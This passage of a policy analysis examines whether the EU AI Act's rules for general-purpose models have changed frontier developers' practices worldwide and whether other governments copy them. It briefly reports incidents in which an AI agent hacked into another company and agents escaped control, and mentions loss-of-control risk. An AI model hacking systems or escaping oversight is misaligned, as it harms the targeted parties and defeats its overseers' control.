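Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks the difficulty will outlast Trump. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (2026) argues that a government can regulate foreign companies through its consumer market only while few politicians are paying attention. Officials settle the details at a technical level, companies set up compliance departments, and by the time opponents organise, the law is hard to undo. The GDPR may have succeeded this way, but each later attempt meets resistance sooner.

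In Leicht's view, AI rules no longer have this protection, because governments everywhere now treat AI as strategically important and the US government watches closely who regulates its technology companies. Leicht thinks the Code's safety chapter implements the Act well, but doubts that the EU could enforce it once it became a real burden. Leicht expects that a developer that found a requirement too annoying would ask the US administration for help, and that even a Democratic administration would not encourage Europeans to keep regulating American AI companies.

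Leicht wrote this before the summer's incidents, which supporters of regulation can now cite in reply. When an AI agent hacks into another company, public attention can now also help the regulator, and a developer would find it awkward to ask Washington to shield it from questions about how that happened. Voters' concerns about AI in the American midterms and the 22 signatures on the Finnish and Norwegian proposal also suggest that demand for oversight has grown. EUalive's October opinion article *Winning the AI race while protecting our rights* goes further and presents the first enforcement moves as evidence that rights can become Europe's source of leverage in AI.

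The reply weakens Leicht's argument but doesn't defeat it. Americans who want someone to supervise AI companies may well prefer Congress to the European Commission. Leicht's prediction is also about enforcement that hurts developers, and answering the Commission's letters doesn't hurt them much. The first serious test would be an order to change a model or keep it off the market while competitors were gaining on its developer. If the Commission gave such an order and kept it in place despite a threat of tariffs, Leicht would have been too pessimistic.

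### Chinese developers of open-weight models

According to McNeil, the enlarged AI Office plans to monitor companies including DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its models. The Act also covers models that are free to download, but the EU has much less leverage over a developer that earns almost nothing in Europe.

Suppose such a company has a worldwide turnover of €200 million and makes €2 million a year in the EU from customers who pay to use its models online. Full compliance would cost €30 million a year. Three per cent of its turnover is €6 million, so the €15 million ceiling applies. With a 10% yearly chance of the maximum fine, the expected cost of ignoring the rules is €1.5 million, less than the company earns in Europe. If the Commission threatened to shut it out, it would leave and lose €2 million. Both amounts are far below the cost of complying. The Commission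 might also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no offices or bank accounts in the EU.

An order to withdraw the model would not achieve much either. The company could close its European service and take down its download page, but people who already had the weights could go on using, copying and sharing them without any contact with the developer.

The EU has more influence over European businesses that use these models. A Dutch software firm that builds a product on a Chinese model, for example, has assets and customers in Europe. If the model's licence excludes the EU, the firm inherits the provider's duties and will have trouble documenting how someone else trained the model. The firm may therefore choose a better documented model. This gives Chinese developers that want European business customers a reason to comply, but it doesn't affect criminals who download the weights.

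Chinese developers also differ in how much they have at stake. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen family of open-weight models, owns the shopping platform AliExpress, which the Commission already supervises under the Digital Services Act. Alibaba has much stronger reasons than a small laboratory to answer the AI Office's letters, because it has a large European business to protect and a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover would be very large.

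CEPS sketches a future in which open-model developers gradually adopt more or less responsible release practices because they care about their reputation and want market access. Europe would shape those practices through trade leverage and the size of its market. This could happen with companies like Alibaba, but it would take years. CEPS also cites a finding by the consultancy PwC that the time between a model's release and its use as a weapon shrank dramatically during 2025. The most important safeguards for open-weight models are therefore those a developer adopts before release, and the EU has the least power over developers that do not need European customers.

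## Have frontier developers changed their worldwide practice because of the EU rules?

Most of the leading American developers have signed the Code of Practice, and several have rewritten their public safety documents since it came out in July 2025. Neither fact establishes a de facto Brussels effect, which requires a developer to adopt or change a practice because of an EU duty and to apply it outside the EU as well.

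It is usually easy to find out whether a practice applies outside the EU, but much harder to find out why it began. The date it began can help. A practice from 2023 can't owe much to the Code, but a change from early 2025 might, because drafts had been public since November 2024. Companies also give reasons, but these aren't always reliable. A developer writing for European officials wants credit for cooperating, but doesn't want to admit that it started testing its models for bioweapons risks because a law required it.

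Comparing companies that signed the Code of Practice with those that refused is of limited use for measuring the Act's effect. Meta refused to sign, but Article 55 of the Act binds it just as it binds OpenAI, which signed. If the two companies behave alike, the Act may have influenced both or neither.

Since January 2026, California has also required large developers to publish safety frameworks, so a change made this year could be due to the EU rules, California's law or both. The best evidence of EU influence is therefore a change that the EU asks for but California does not.

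### Who signed the Code

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI, along with many smaller firms. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list has shrunk a little from August 2025, when TechInformed counted more than 25 signatories. One small firm, Accexible, was still on the Commission's list in April 2026 but was gone by September.

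Anthropic said it would sign because the Code advances transparency, safety and accountability, principles it had long supported, and that the safety frameworks the Code requires build on its own policy. OpenAI likewise wrote that signing reinforced many measures it had pioneered. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, hoped the Code would give Europeans access to good AI tools, but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe, for example by exposing trade secrets.

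Companies also had a practical incentive to sign the code, since signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only part of the Code and criticized the rest as "overreach". No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, and no large Chinese developer had signed by September 2026.

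If Anthropic and OpenAI are right that the Code resembles what they were already doing, signing it committed them to little new. But companies that wanted to look like leaders would likely say the same thing, so their documents are better evidence than their statements.

### What the 47% figure means

The effect seems much broader in data that the Thomson Reuters Foundation collected on 2,973 companies worldwide. Of the companies that cite the AI Act in their governance disclosures, 47% have headquarters outside the EU. The foundation treats this as evidence of a Brussels effect, according to Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*.

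But the 47% is a share of a small group. Only 13% of the companies, about 386, have any formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53%, or about 205, cite the Act. The 47% of these that are outside the EU amount to about 96 companies, roughly 3% of the sample. About 34 of the 96 (35%) are American.

Hajdari writes that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. But a headquarters outside the EU doesn't show that a company is exempt, and Hajdari later says that the Act can bind non-EU firms. A Boston software company that sells a hiring tool in Spain, for example, has good reason to mention the Act in its annual report. The foundation found the effect concentrated "where market incentives to align are strongest", but companies with strong European business are also the ones the Act is most likely to bind. Many of the 96 companies may simply be acknowledging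 a law that applies to them.

Citing a law also doesn't show that a company has changed its conduct. Companies that mention the Act tend to do well on basics such as board oversight, and among them, non-EU companies do better than EU ones. However, a company that writes detailed disclosures about AI probably had better governance to begin with. The sample covers many kinds of businesses, most of which use AI rather than build it, so it provides very little evidence about the few companies that train frontier models.

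### Safety frameworks are older than the Code

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says that the non-profit, which tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed later that year, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at an intergovernmental summit in Seoul, a group of developers promised to publish their own frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others later did.

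The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the Seoul promise, all came before the first draft of the Code. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the framework that the Code requires as similar to these existing policies. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's safety measures with what companies were already doing. So on the basic idea of having a framework, influence ran mainly from the companies to Brussels.

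The Seoul promise worked only in part. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), another study with the same lead author, found that twelve companies had published a framework and six had promised one but not published it. The six included Mistral and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework.

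The study scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company defines the maximum risk it will accept. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% if the framework didn't mention the matter to 100% if it covered it in full. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it.

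Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. But a company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most could do much better by adopting measures already in other companies' frameworks.

Seven of the twelve companies, counting xAI, appear on the Commission's 2026 list of signatories. Their median score is 18%, compared with 16% for the other five. Meta, which is not on the list, scored 21%, slightly higher than Google, which is on it and scored 20%. Whether a company signed the Code is therefore almost no guide to how good its framework was. The comparison works better as a baseline than as a test of the Code's effect, because some of the frameworks predate the Code. The Anthropic version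 in the study, for instance, dates from May 2025. The scores also measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

xAI's framework became less specific just after the company signed. A draft had set particular capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues note that the final version of August 2025 removed them. The Code's safety chapter, which xAI had signed only weeks before, calls for measurable danger levels.

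### Did the frameworks improve as enforcement approached?

In the following year, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine developers for the index, using evidence collected up to 3 June.

The timing suggests that regulation had some influence, but once again, whether a company signed the Code explains little. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth without signing. Mistral, which had signed everything, came last, and the index urged it to publish a full framework. Mistral may have sent one to the AI Office privately, since signatories don't have to publish the full text. The index also counts signing the Code as one of its 37 indicators, which if anything should have helped Mistral's grade.

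On one important point, companies moved in the opposite direction from the Code. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to their danger limits. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. Signatories to the Code promise not to continue developing or using a model whose risk is unacceptable, whatever their rivals do.

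This gives the Code some value even where it repeats older company policy. Companies can't rewrite the Act when competition gets tougher, as they can with a voluntary pledge. Anthropic made a similar argument about California's law in December 2025, writing that legal requirements stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Outsiders can't tell whether the EU duty has stopped any company from weakening its commitments, because nobody knows how far the companies would have retreated without it.

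### What the EU added to the frameworks

The clearest sign of EU influence is when a developer assesses its models for harmful manipulation. This is one of four risks that the Code requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess. California's law covers the other three in some form but not manipulation, so a company that adds it is probably not doing so because of California's law.

OpenAI tracked persuasion in its original 2023 framework but removed it in April 2025. It covered the subject again in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a new document written for both the EU Code and the California law. Anthropic's compliance framework did not list harmful manipulation when it came out in December 2025. Anthropic had added it by July 2026 but gave no reason. Anthropic's older voluntary policy, which the company says reflects best practice rather than legal requirements,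 still had no threshold for harmful manipulation.

Google added a danger level for manipulation in the version of its safety framework dated 22 September 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind updates AI safety framework for advanced risks*. That was seven weeks after the EU duties took effect. Google's researchers had already been studying manipulation by AI, so the company might have added it anyway. But it is unlikely to be a coincidence that three developers made the same addition within about a year, two of them in documents written for regulators.

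It is less clear that anyone behaves differently as a result. So far, the EU rules have led OpenAI to list manipulation as a danger more than to test for it before release. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and has not defined danger levels for it as it has for cyberattacks. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three dangers but is still developing a method for manipulation, and it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

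The Code's wording has also spread. OpenAI's new framework defines loss of control by combining the Code's phrase about being unable to direct, modify or shut down a model with a list of crimes from California's law. A heading in its security section, on "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", also comes from the Code. The same unusual phrase appears in the glossary of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), although its footnote on influences cites METR, the British government and other companies, but not the EU.

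Somebody at Google had probably read the Code closely, given the shared wording, but that wording could describe security measures that Google had already been using for years.

Google's April 2026 revision made a more substantial change. Earlier versions recommended a basic security level for models with dangerous abilities in biology, cyberattacks or manipulation. The new version adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a government. A commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, gives examples of such protection, including background checks for staff with sensitive access and round-the-clock incident response.

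These are very similar to the attackers the Code tells companies to plan for. The change came four months before the Commission could enforce the rules, and it would protect the same weights that serve customers in Brazil and Japan. It is the strongest candidate for a worldwide change in the frameworks themselves. However, Google gives no legal reason for it, and insider theft was becoming a bigger worry for the whole industry. Google may also accept a lower level of security if, for example, it matches what other companies give similar models.

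Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a voluntary policy and a separate compliance framework, while Google has a single document. Keeping the two separate lets a company revise its compliance framework for each new law without changing its voluntary policy. In its announcement, OpenAI describes the new framework as applying parts of its existing approach to specific regulatory obligations, so the framework seems to restate OpenAI's existing practice in legal terms more than change it.

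Other developers may pick up the Code's structure indirectly. In 2025 METR released *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a public-domain template for companies that need a framework. The template draws primarily on the Code and secondarily on METR's survey of company policies. A start-up outside Europe that fills it in will end up with a framework based largely on the Code, even if it has no European customers.

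### Training-data summaries

The Act created a new kind of public document, the training-data summary. Developers had previously described their training data in research papers and the notes released with their models, but they had no common format, and many had disclosed less over the years. California has also required a summary of training data since January 2026, but documents that follow the AI Office's template are clearly a result of the EU requirement.

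The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, searched for these summaries just as the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab reports finding 39 and assessing 38 of them. It judged that another 20 models should have had a summary and did not, excluding older models whose developers have until August 2027 to publish one. If the lab is right about which models the duty covers, about a third of the required summaries were missing a year after the duty began.

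The summaries mostly received a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Under the template, developers should name the websites their crawlers collected, but none did. Many said they used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without saying which edition. Each edition contains different pages, so an author can't tell from this whether a model was trained on her blog.

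Some summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI put its summary in a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. Google used one document for a whole model family, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones that showed differences between models in the same family. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab could not tell why. A developer might argue that the two are versions of one model and need only one summary.

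The lab found just one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu or Huawei, although all five had recently released models. The Act itself requires the summary, even for open-source models, so refusing to sign the Code can't explain why these are missing.

The lab campaigns for more disclosure and marks strictly, so another assessor might have given better grades. Its basic finding is still strong evidence of a real but limited change. Dozens of documents that people anywhere can read probably would not exist in this form without the Act. There is no sign yet that developers have changed their training data, which would affect the models themselves.

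### Outside testing, model reports and incidents

Frontier developers let outsiders test their models well before the Code required it. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) says the company has for years brought outside experts into testing and published system cards, which describe a model's abilities and test results. Anthropic says the groups that have evaluated its models include the British and American government testing institutes and METR.

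The Code goes further by requiring outside testing of models with systemic risk by default, with limited exceptions. The new frameworks do not clearly follow this rule. OpenAI says it "may solicit" input from outside experts. Google will involve outsiders where "required or appropriate", but does not explain when that is or what information they would get. According to the commentary on Google's framework, Anthropic has been more specific, promising outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions. That promise, however, is part of Anthropic's voluntary policy.

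There is no public evidence that the EU duty has led any of the companies to use more outside testers or to give testers better access, though the companies may have promised the AI Office more in confidence.

Model reports are a clearer case of one document serving several regulators. OpenAI says it records its risk assessments in a single report, which it calls a Safety and Security Model Report for the EU and a transparency report for California. It also still publishes system cards.

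Yet OpenAI limits some duties to the EU. In its framework, it promises to update a model's report when new evidence undermines the case for the model's safety, but only for models "subject to the EU AI Act". The promise would not cover a model available only in the United States, though for a model sold worldwide, an update prompted by the EU rule could still lead to a better safeguard for everyone. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the Code, and its board oversees the risks "for EU purposes".

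Incident reports are even easier to keep within one jurisdiction. After the first report, the Code requires an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025). OpenAI detects and investigates incidents under a single internal plan, then checks which laws require a report and sends one to the appropriate authorities. It may also tell others voluntarily.

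The detection system therefore works for users everywhere, but a government without a reporting law may not be told what it finds. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's escaped agents before the public knew. California also requires incident reporting, so the EU is only partly responsible for the system behind those reports.

None of the three companies' frameworks mentions a model safeguard added, or a release cancelled, because of Article 55. Those would be the most important kind of change for people outside Europe. The companies may have made such changes without disclosing them, since the full model reports are confidential, but there is no public example.

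### The clearest change came from another part of the Act

A different EU duty has already changed what Claude users get around the world. Article 50 of the Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 and has its own voluntary code, which Anthropic signed.

Anthropic now watermarks the text its new Claude models write with a hidden pattern, and attaches signed information about origin to image files. It plans to do the same for older models. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* reports that the text watermark is meant to survive copying and light editing, though heavy rewriting can remove it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) quotes the company as saying it applies the marks "wherever Claude is offered,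 worldwide".

This change can be attributed to the EU rules more clearly than most. On 23 July Anthropic said it was still preparing to comply with watermarking laws by their deadlines. It began marking text when the EU duty took effect, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* presents the marks as the company's way of meeting the EU code's commitments. California began to require hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio on the same day, but its law doesn't cover text.

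The effect is noticeable outside Europe. Axios points out that an American press officer who asks Claude to tidy up a statement may send out a document that a detector links to AI. Anthropic warns that a mark shows only that Claude may have processed the text.

Text also crosses borders easily, which helps explain why Anthropic didn't limit the marks to European accounts. Someone in Texas can generate a paragraph and email it to Berlin, and the Act can apply to a foreign provider when people in the EU use its system's output. Anthropic may therefore have acted partly out of legal caution rather than freely choosing to apply one standard.

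Competitors are making similar changes, but less completely. OpenAI was already adding watermarks to images in May 2026, before the duty applied, and said in July that it was working on marks for text. Google and Microsoft signed the Article 50 code. So did Meta, which had objected to the Code for general-purpose models but evidently does not object to every voluntary code from Brussels.

The watermark is good evidence that an EU rule can change a frontier product worldwide, but it does not show that the duties for general-purpose models have done the same. A watermark has little effect on most users and is awkward to limit to one region, whereas much of what Chapter V requires is paperwork that a company can send to the AI Office alone.

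The table gives a judgment for each practice. "Written down" means leading developers were already doing most of the practice before the EU required it.

| Practice | Judgment | Reach outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Having a safety framework | Written down | Worldwide, mostly for reasons older than the Code |
| Listing manipulation among the severe risks | Changed, probably because of the Code | The frameworks also cover models sold elsewhere, but OpenAI's testing is at an early stage |
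| Protecting model weights | Possibly changed at Google | Worldwide, since the same weights serve all customers |
| Publishing training-data summaries | Changed because of the Act | Anyone can read them, but only models offered in the EU need one |
| Using outside testers | No public sign of change | Worldwide where it already happened |
| Reporting on a model's risks | Written down, with new EU procedures | The assessment is shared, but some updates are promised only for models under the Act |
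| Reporting incidents to authorities | Changed, partly because of California | Detection is worldwide, but required reports go only to certain governments |
| Adding safeguards or withholding models | No public sign of change | None that anyone can attribute to Article 55 |
| Marking AI-generated text | Changed at Anthropic because of Article 50 | Worldwide |

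## Are other governments copying the EU's rules for general-purpose models?

Few governments have copied the AI Act, and most of those that did adopted its system of risk levels but not its duties for general-purpose models. Claims about the Act's influence abroad often don't distinguish between the two parts, though a country can adopt the risk levels without changing anything for frontier developers.

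### Risk levels and model duties

The Act's risk levels depend on what people use an AI system for. The EU bans a few uses outright and sets strict rules for high-risk ones, such as deciding who gets a loan. If another country passes a law of this kind, a bank there that builds a loan-assessment program on an American company's model has to check its program, but the American company doesn't have to test the model for dangerous abilities or report to anyone. It would have to do so only if the country had also copied the duties in Chapter V, the strictest of which depend on how capable the model is.

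Few governments have copied even the AI Act's risk levels. CEPA reports that Peru has two AI laws similar to the EU's approach, and found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar ones. Canada's bill expired when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, according to *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), a study of South Korea's AI law. Park lists more places with broad AI laws or bills, including Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Vietnam, but a law can cover AI in every sector without copying the EU's. CEPA also mentions Norway, which is adopting the AI Act itself. This is not a Brussels effect, because Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, whose treaty extends most single-market law to it.

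Timing probably explains part of the gap between the two kinds of copying. Brazil's bill dates from May 2023, and Peru passed its main AI law that July. Legislatures working from the Commission's 2021 proposal could not have copied Chapter V, which the EU added later.

### The twenty-jurisdiction study

The most detailed comparison so far is the August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues. It covers the EU and other jurisdictions, including Japan, India, the United Kingdom, Kenya and Peru.

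In June and July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' guidance for provisions on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, banning dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. A document counted only if it defined general-purpose AI (or a subtype such as generative AI) or dealt with risks specific to it, such as help with biological weapons. This rule excluded laws about AI in general, which makes the study useful for separating Chapter V from the risk levels.

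The researchers recorded each relevant section of a document separately, noting who had to act and whether the document was binding. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing in an area. They used an AI model to suggest many of the entries and checked each one against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

They found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 of the provisions (22%) were in binding law, and the rest were in guidance, strategies and unpassed bills. Half of the jurisdictions had no binding national provisions of their own.

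| Jurisdiction | Binding provisions | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 26 | Model developers, but also banned uses such as scraping facial images |
| Brazil | 18 | Courts, elections and crime |
| United Kingdom | 12 | Online safety and crime |
| South Korea | 8 | AI companies, including developers of the most powerful models |
| Seven others, including Taiwan, Australia and Dubai's financial free zone | 21 | Mostly matters that governments already regulated, such as online services and data protection |

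The totals make Brazil and the United Kingdom look closer to the EU than they are. All twelve British provisions come from the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none imposes a duty on developers of general-purpose models. Brazil's binding rules cover matters such as how judges use AI and who may distribute fake campaign videos. The totals also count how many sections a government has written, which is a poor measure of how strict those sections are.

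Schwab and colleagues acknowledge another bias. They built their categories partly from the AI Act, so the EU was bound to cover them most completely. But this bias doesn't explain why there are no duties on developers elsewhere, because a duty to assess a model's risks would have counted wherever a government got the idea.

### South Korea's partial copy

The study contradicts itself on South Korea. Its abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models, but a later section says that South Korea does, under Article 30 of its AI law.

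The abstract appears to be right. In the English text from South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), Article 30 is headed "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", and CEPA also describes outside certification in South Korea as optional. The binding duty is in Article 32, "Obligation to ensure AI safety". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, it applies to companies whose systems exceed a computing threshold. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send their results to the ministry.

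South Korea therefore requires risk assessment but does not explicitly require developers to test the model. The difference may be small in practice, since a company can hardly judge whether its model helps with cyberattacks without testing it. It would matter more in a dispute over a skipped test, because the AI Office could point to an explicit duty in Article 55, while the Korean ministry would have to argue that the assessment was inadequate without the test.

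Park writes that South Korea modelled its law on the AI Act but made it less strict. Park says the ministry wanted to legislate quickly and extend its authority to AI, and needed support from activist groups and progressive lawmakers who favoured strong safeguards. This differs from Bradford's theory, which involves lobbying by exporters.

The National Assembly passed the law in December 2024, and it took effect with its implementing decree on 22 January 2026. Much of it follows the EU's risk levels. The "high-impact" uses in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation, include medical devices, hiring, loans and the assessment of school pupils, all of which also appear in some form among the EU's high-risk uses. Unlike the EU, South Korea bans no uses of AI. Its tier for the most powerful models is a looser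 version of the EU's:

| | EU | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Effect of crossing it | The Act presumes systemic risk, and the developer can contest this | The duties apply only if the model is also state-of-the-art and could have a severe impact |
| Testing | Explicit duty, including adversarial testing | Not spelled out |
| Severe dangers | The Code names four, including weapons and loss of control | The law names no catastrophic danger |
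| Serious incidents | Developers report to the AI Office | The law had no reporting channel for them as of July 2026, though a draft notice might add one |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won (about $21,000) |

The EU would thus presume that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but South Korea's safety duty would not apply to it. While the decree was being drafted in 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that no model in South Korea or elsewhere met South Korea's standard yet, although the government expected some to do so soon. South Korea has no counterpart to the EU's requirements for a copyright policy and a public summary of training data.

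The fine is hundreds of times smaller than the EU's, and a developer might not have to pay it for neglecting its risk assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum lists three grounds for a fine: disobeying an order from the ministry, failing to notify users about AI, and failing to appoint a local representative. A developer that neglected its assessment would apparently be fined only if it then ignored an order to fix it. The ministry has stronger tools, including inspections and orders to stop a practice immediately. But it has given companies a grace period, and Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that officials may extend it.

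It's fair to call the Korean law a partial copy of the AI Act, but some of its best-known features came from other countries. Park traces the term "high-impact AI" to Canada's failed bill, and the ministry took the American figure of 10^26 into account when it set the threshold.

Even a weak Korean duty could help EU practice spread. A developer that has already written a risk assessment for the AI Office can reuse much of it in Korea. Christoph's proposal for reports that several regulators can read makes more sense if a second government wants one.

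### Brazil, Peru and Vietnam

Brazil's bill would go further than South Korea's law if it passed. Schwab and colleagues found that it would require developers to assess risks, carry out evaluations and report incidents. It also sorts AI into excessive, high and lower risk, much as the EU does. Brazil's Senate approved the bill in December 2024, after industry opposition had weakened some of the high-risk provisions, and it was still in committee in the lower house at the end of July 2026. The bill leaves it to a regulator to set the deadline for reporting incidents, and the regulator has not yet done so.

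Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have also drafted bills that would impose duties on developers, but none had passed by then. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that the Chilean government's bill closely follows the AI Act, and that businesses, academics and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings. The Chilean government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it either. These bills show that the EU's ideas have influenced drafters in other countries, but they don't yet bind developers.

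Peru is CEPA's strongest example of copying, and it shows most clearly why the two parts of the Act should be counted separately. In September 2025 the government issued detailed regulations to accompany its 2023 law, and they took effect in January 2026. Although Chapter V was available to copy by then, Schwab and colleagues found no Peruvian definition of general-purpose AI and no provision on assessing models' risks, evaluating models or reporting their incidents. The only relevant binding text they found was a criminal statute. An American developer selling to Peruvians has nothing like Article 55 to comply with there. CEPA adds that, according to analysts, Peru lacks the oversight to enforce even the rules it has passed.

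Vietnam may also have copied the EU's general scheme. Park groups its AI law with the EU's because both apply one set of rules across sectors. The National Assembly passed the law in December 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. It replaced AI provisions the Assembly had adopted six months before passing it. Vietnam was not in the twenty-jurisdiction study, and Park's classification does not show whether the law has duties like those in Chapter V.

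### Governments that chose another route

The United Kingdom tests frontier models itself instead of requiring developers to do so. Its AI Security Institute examines models that companies choose to submit. It has no statutory mandate and cannot make a company change a model, whatever the results. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body for evaluating AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings.

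The EU may have borrowed the idea of testing for "human uplift" from Britain. These tests measure how much more a person can do with a model than without it, for example when planning to make a toxin. Schwab and colleagues found such tests in only two documents, the British institute's approach to evaluations from February 2024 and the EU's Code of Practice, published 17 months later.

Japan's 2025 AI law relies on guidance and cooperation and has no penalties. The government makes more specific demands of companies through procurement. Under a June 2026 guideline, suppliers of generative AI to the government have to complete check sheets on testing, with one check before release and another after a major update to the model. The guideline isn't legally binding, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". A frontier developer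 that wants Japanese government contracts may therefore feel more pressure from a check sheet than from South Korea's statute.

China matters more than any of these countries for frontier models, because it is home to many of the leading developers. According to Park, China has regulated particular applications, with separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content. The first three took effect before the EU adopted the AI Act. Chinese scholars proposed a broad AI law in 2024, but Park thinks it is unlikely to be adopted.

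### No reward for copying

The AI Act has no counterpart to the adequacy decisions that reward countries for following the GDPR. If Chile copied the Act's Chapter V word for word, a Chilean developer would still have to give the AI Office the same documents.

The EU could in theory reward governments that copy its rules by signing recognition agreements, under which it accepts another country's checks. Article 39 of the AI Act already allows foreign bodies to certify high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU. But developers don't need a certificate to sell general-purpose models, so the EU would need a different kind of agreement, in which the AI Office accepted, for example, a risk assessment that the developer had prepared for the Korean ministry.

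Such an agreement would mostly benefit American companies, since they build most of the models. The GDPR's reward was valuable to governments because thousands of local businesses handle personal data. Schwab and colleagues chose their jurisdictions because they have no frontier developer, so these governments have few local companies that would benefit. Canada's Cohere, for example, might benefit if its models exceeded the EU's lower threshold.

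Technical standards are more likely to make rules compatible. If the EU based an official standard on an international one, developers could use the same tests in the EU and South Korea. Park recommends international standards to countries that want a lighter version of the EU's law, because such standards offer flexibility without leaving the legal duties vague.

As of August 2026, however, the EU had no such standard for general-purpose models. Any developer that met the standard would benefit, whether or not its home country had copied the Act, so a common standard would make copying easier without giving governments a reason to do it.

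The Brussels effect on companies may even weaken that reason. An expert who reviewed the Swiss results said Switzerland lacks rules because it relies on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU. The Swiss can benefit from safer models without passing or enforcing their own rules.

CEPA gives other reasons why few governments have copied the AI Act. The Act is long and confusing, and mixes product safety with fundamental rights and voluntary codes. It also imposes large costs before a company can sell a high-risk system, while many governments expect AI to bring more benefits than harms. CEPA thinks a scandal could lead more governments to copy the Act, because politicians in a hurry would have a law ready to use.

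### Following, learning or staying out

Drawing on a theory called experimentalist governance, Crum predicts that governments will borrow selectively from one another. In this theory, governments also watch one another's results. Their rules may converge over time if some prove effective, or stay different because countries' circumstances differ.

South Korea fits this description well because it combined a European structure with a Canadian term and an American number, then made the result less strict. The possible British influence on the Code also fits, because Crum expects the EU to borrow from others as well as be copied.

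Still, the evidence for borrowing is stronger than the evidence for learning. Governments can't have learned much from the results of the EU's rules for general-purpose models, because the Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2026. Some governments may simply not want to burden an industry they hope to attract. For example, an expert in Canada told Schwab and colleagues that the government's preference for sector-by-sector rules reflected its priority of commercialising AI. Crum's theory would be more convincing if governments changed their laws after seeing how the EU's had worked.

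Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, warned that successfully copying the EU's rules could do harm. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power, and protecting fundamental rights is not a sufficient legal basis on its own. The EU therefore based the AI Act on its power to regulate the single market and used the methods of product safety law.

Product safety law measures risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity. This works reasonably well for a machine that might injure someone, but less well for hiring software that puts older applicants at a slight disadvantage at hundreds of companies. Each decision does little harm, but together they shut people out of work. Most national parliaments can legislate on rights directly, so they don't need to copy the Act's use of product safety law, which works around a constitutional problem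 they don't have.

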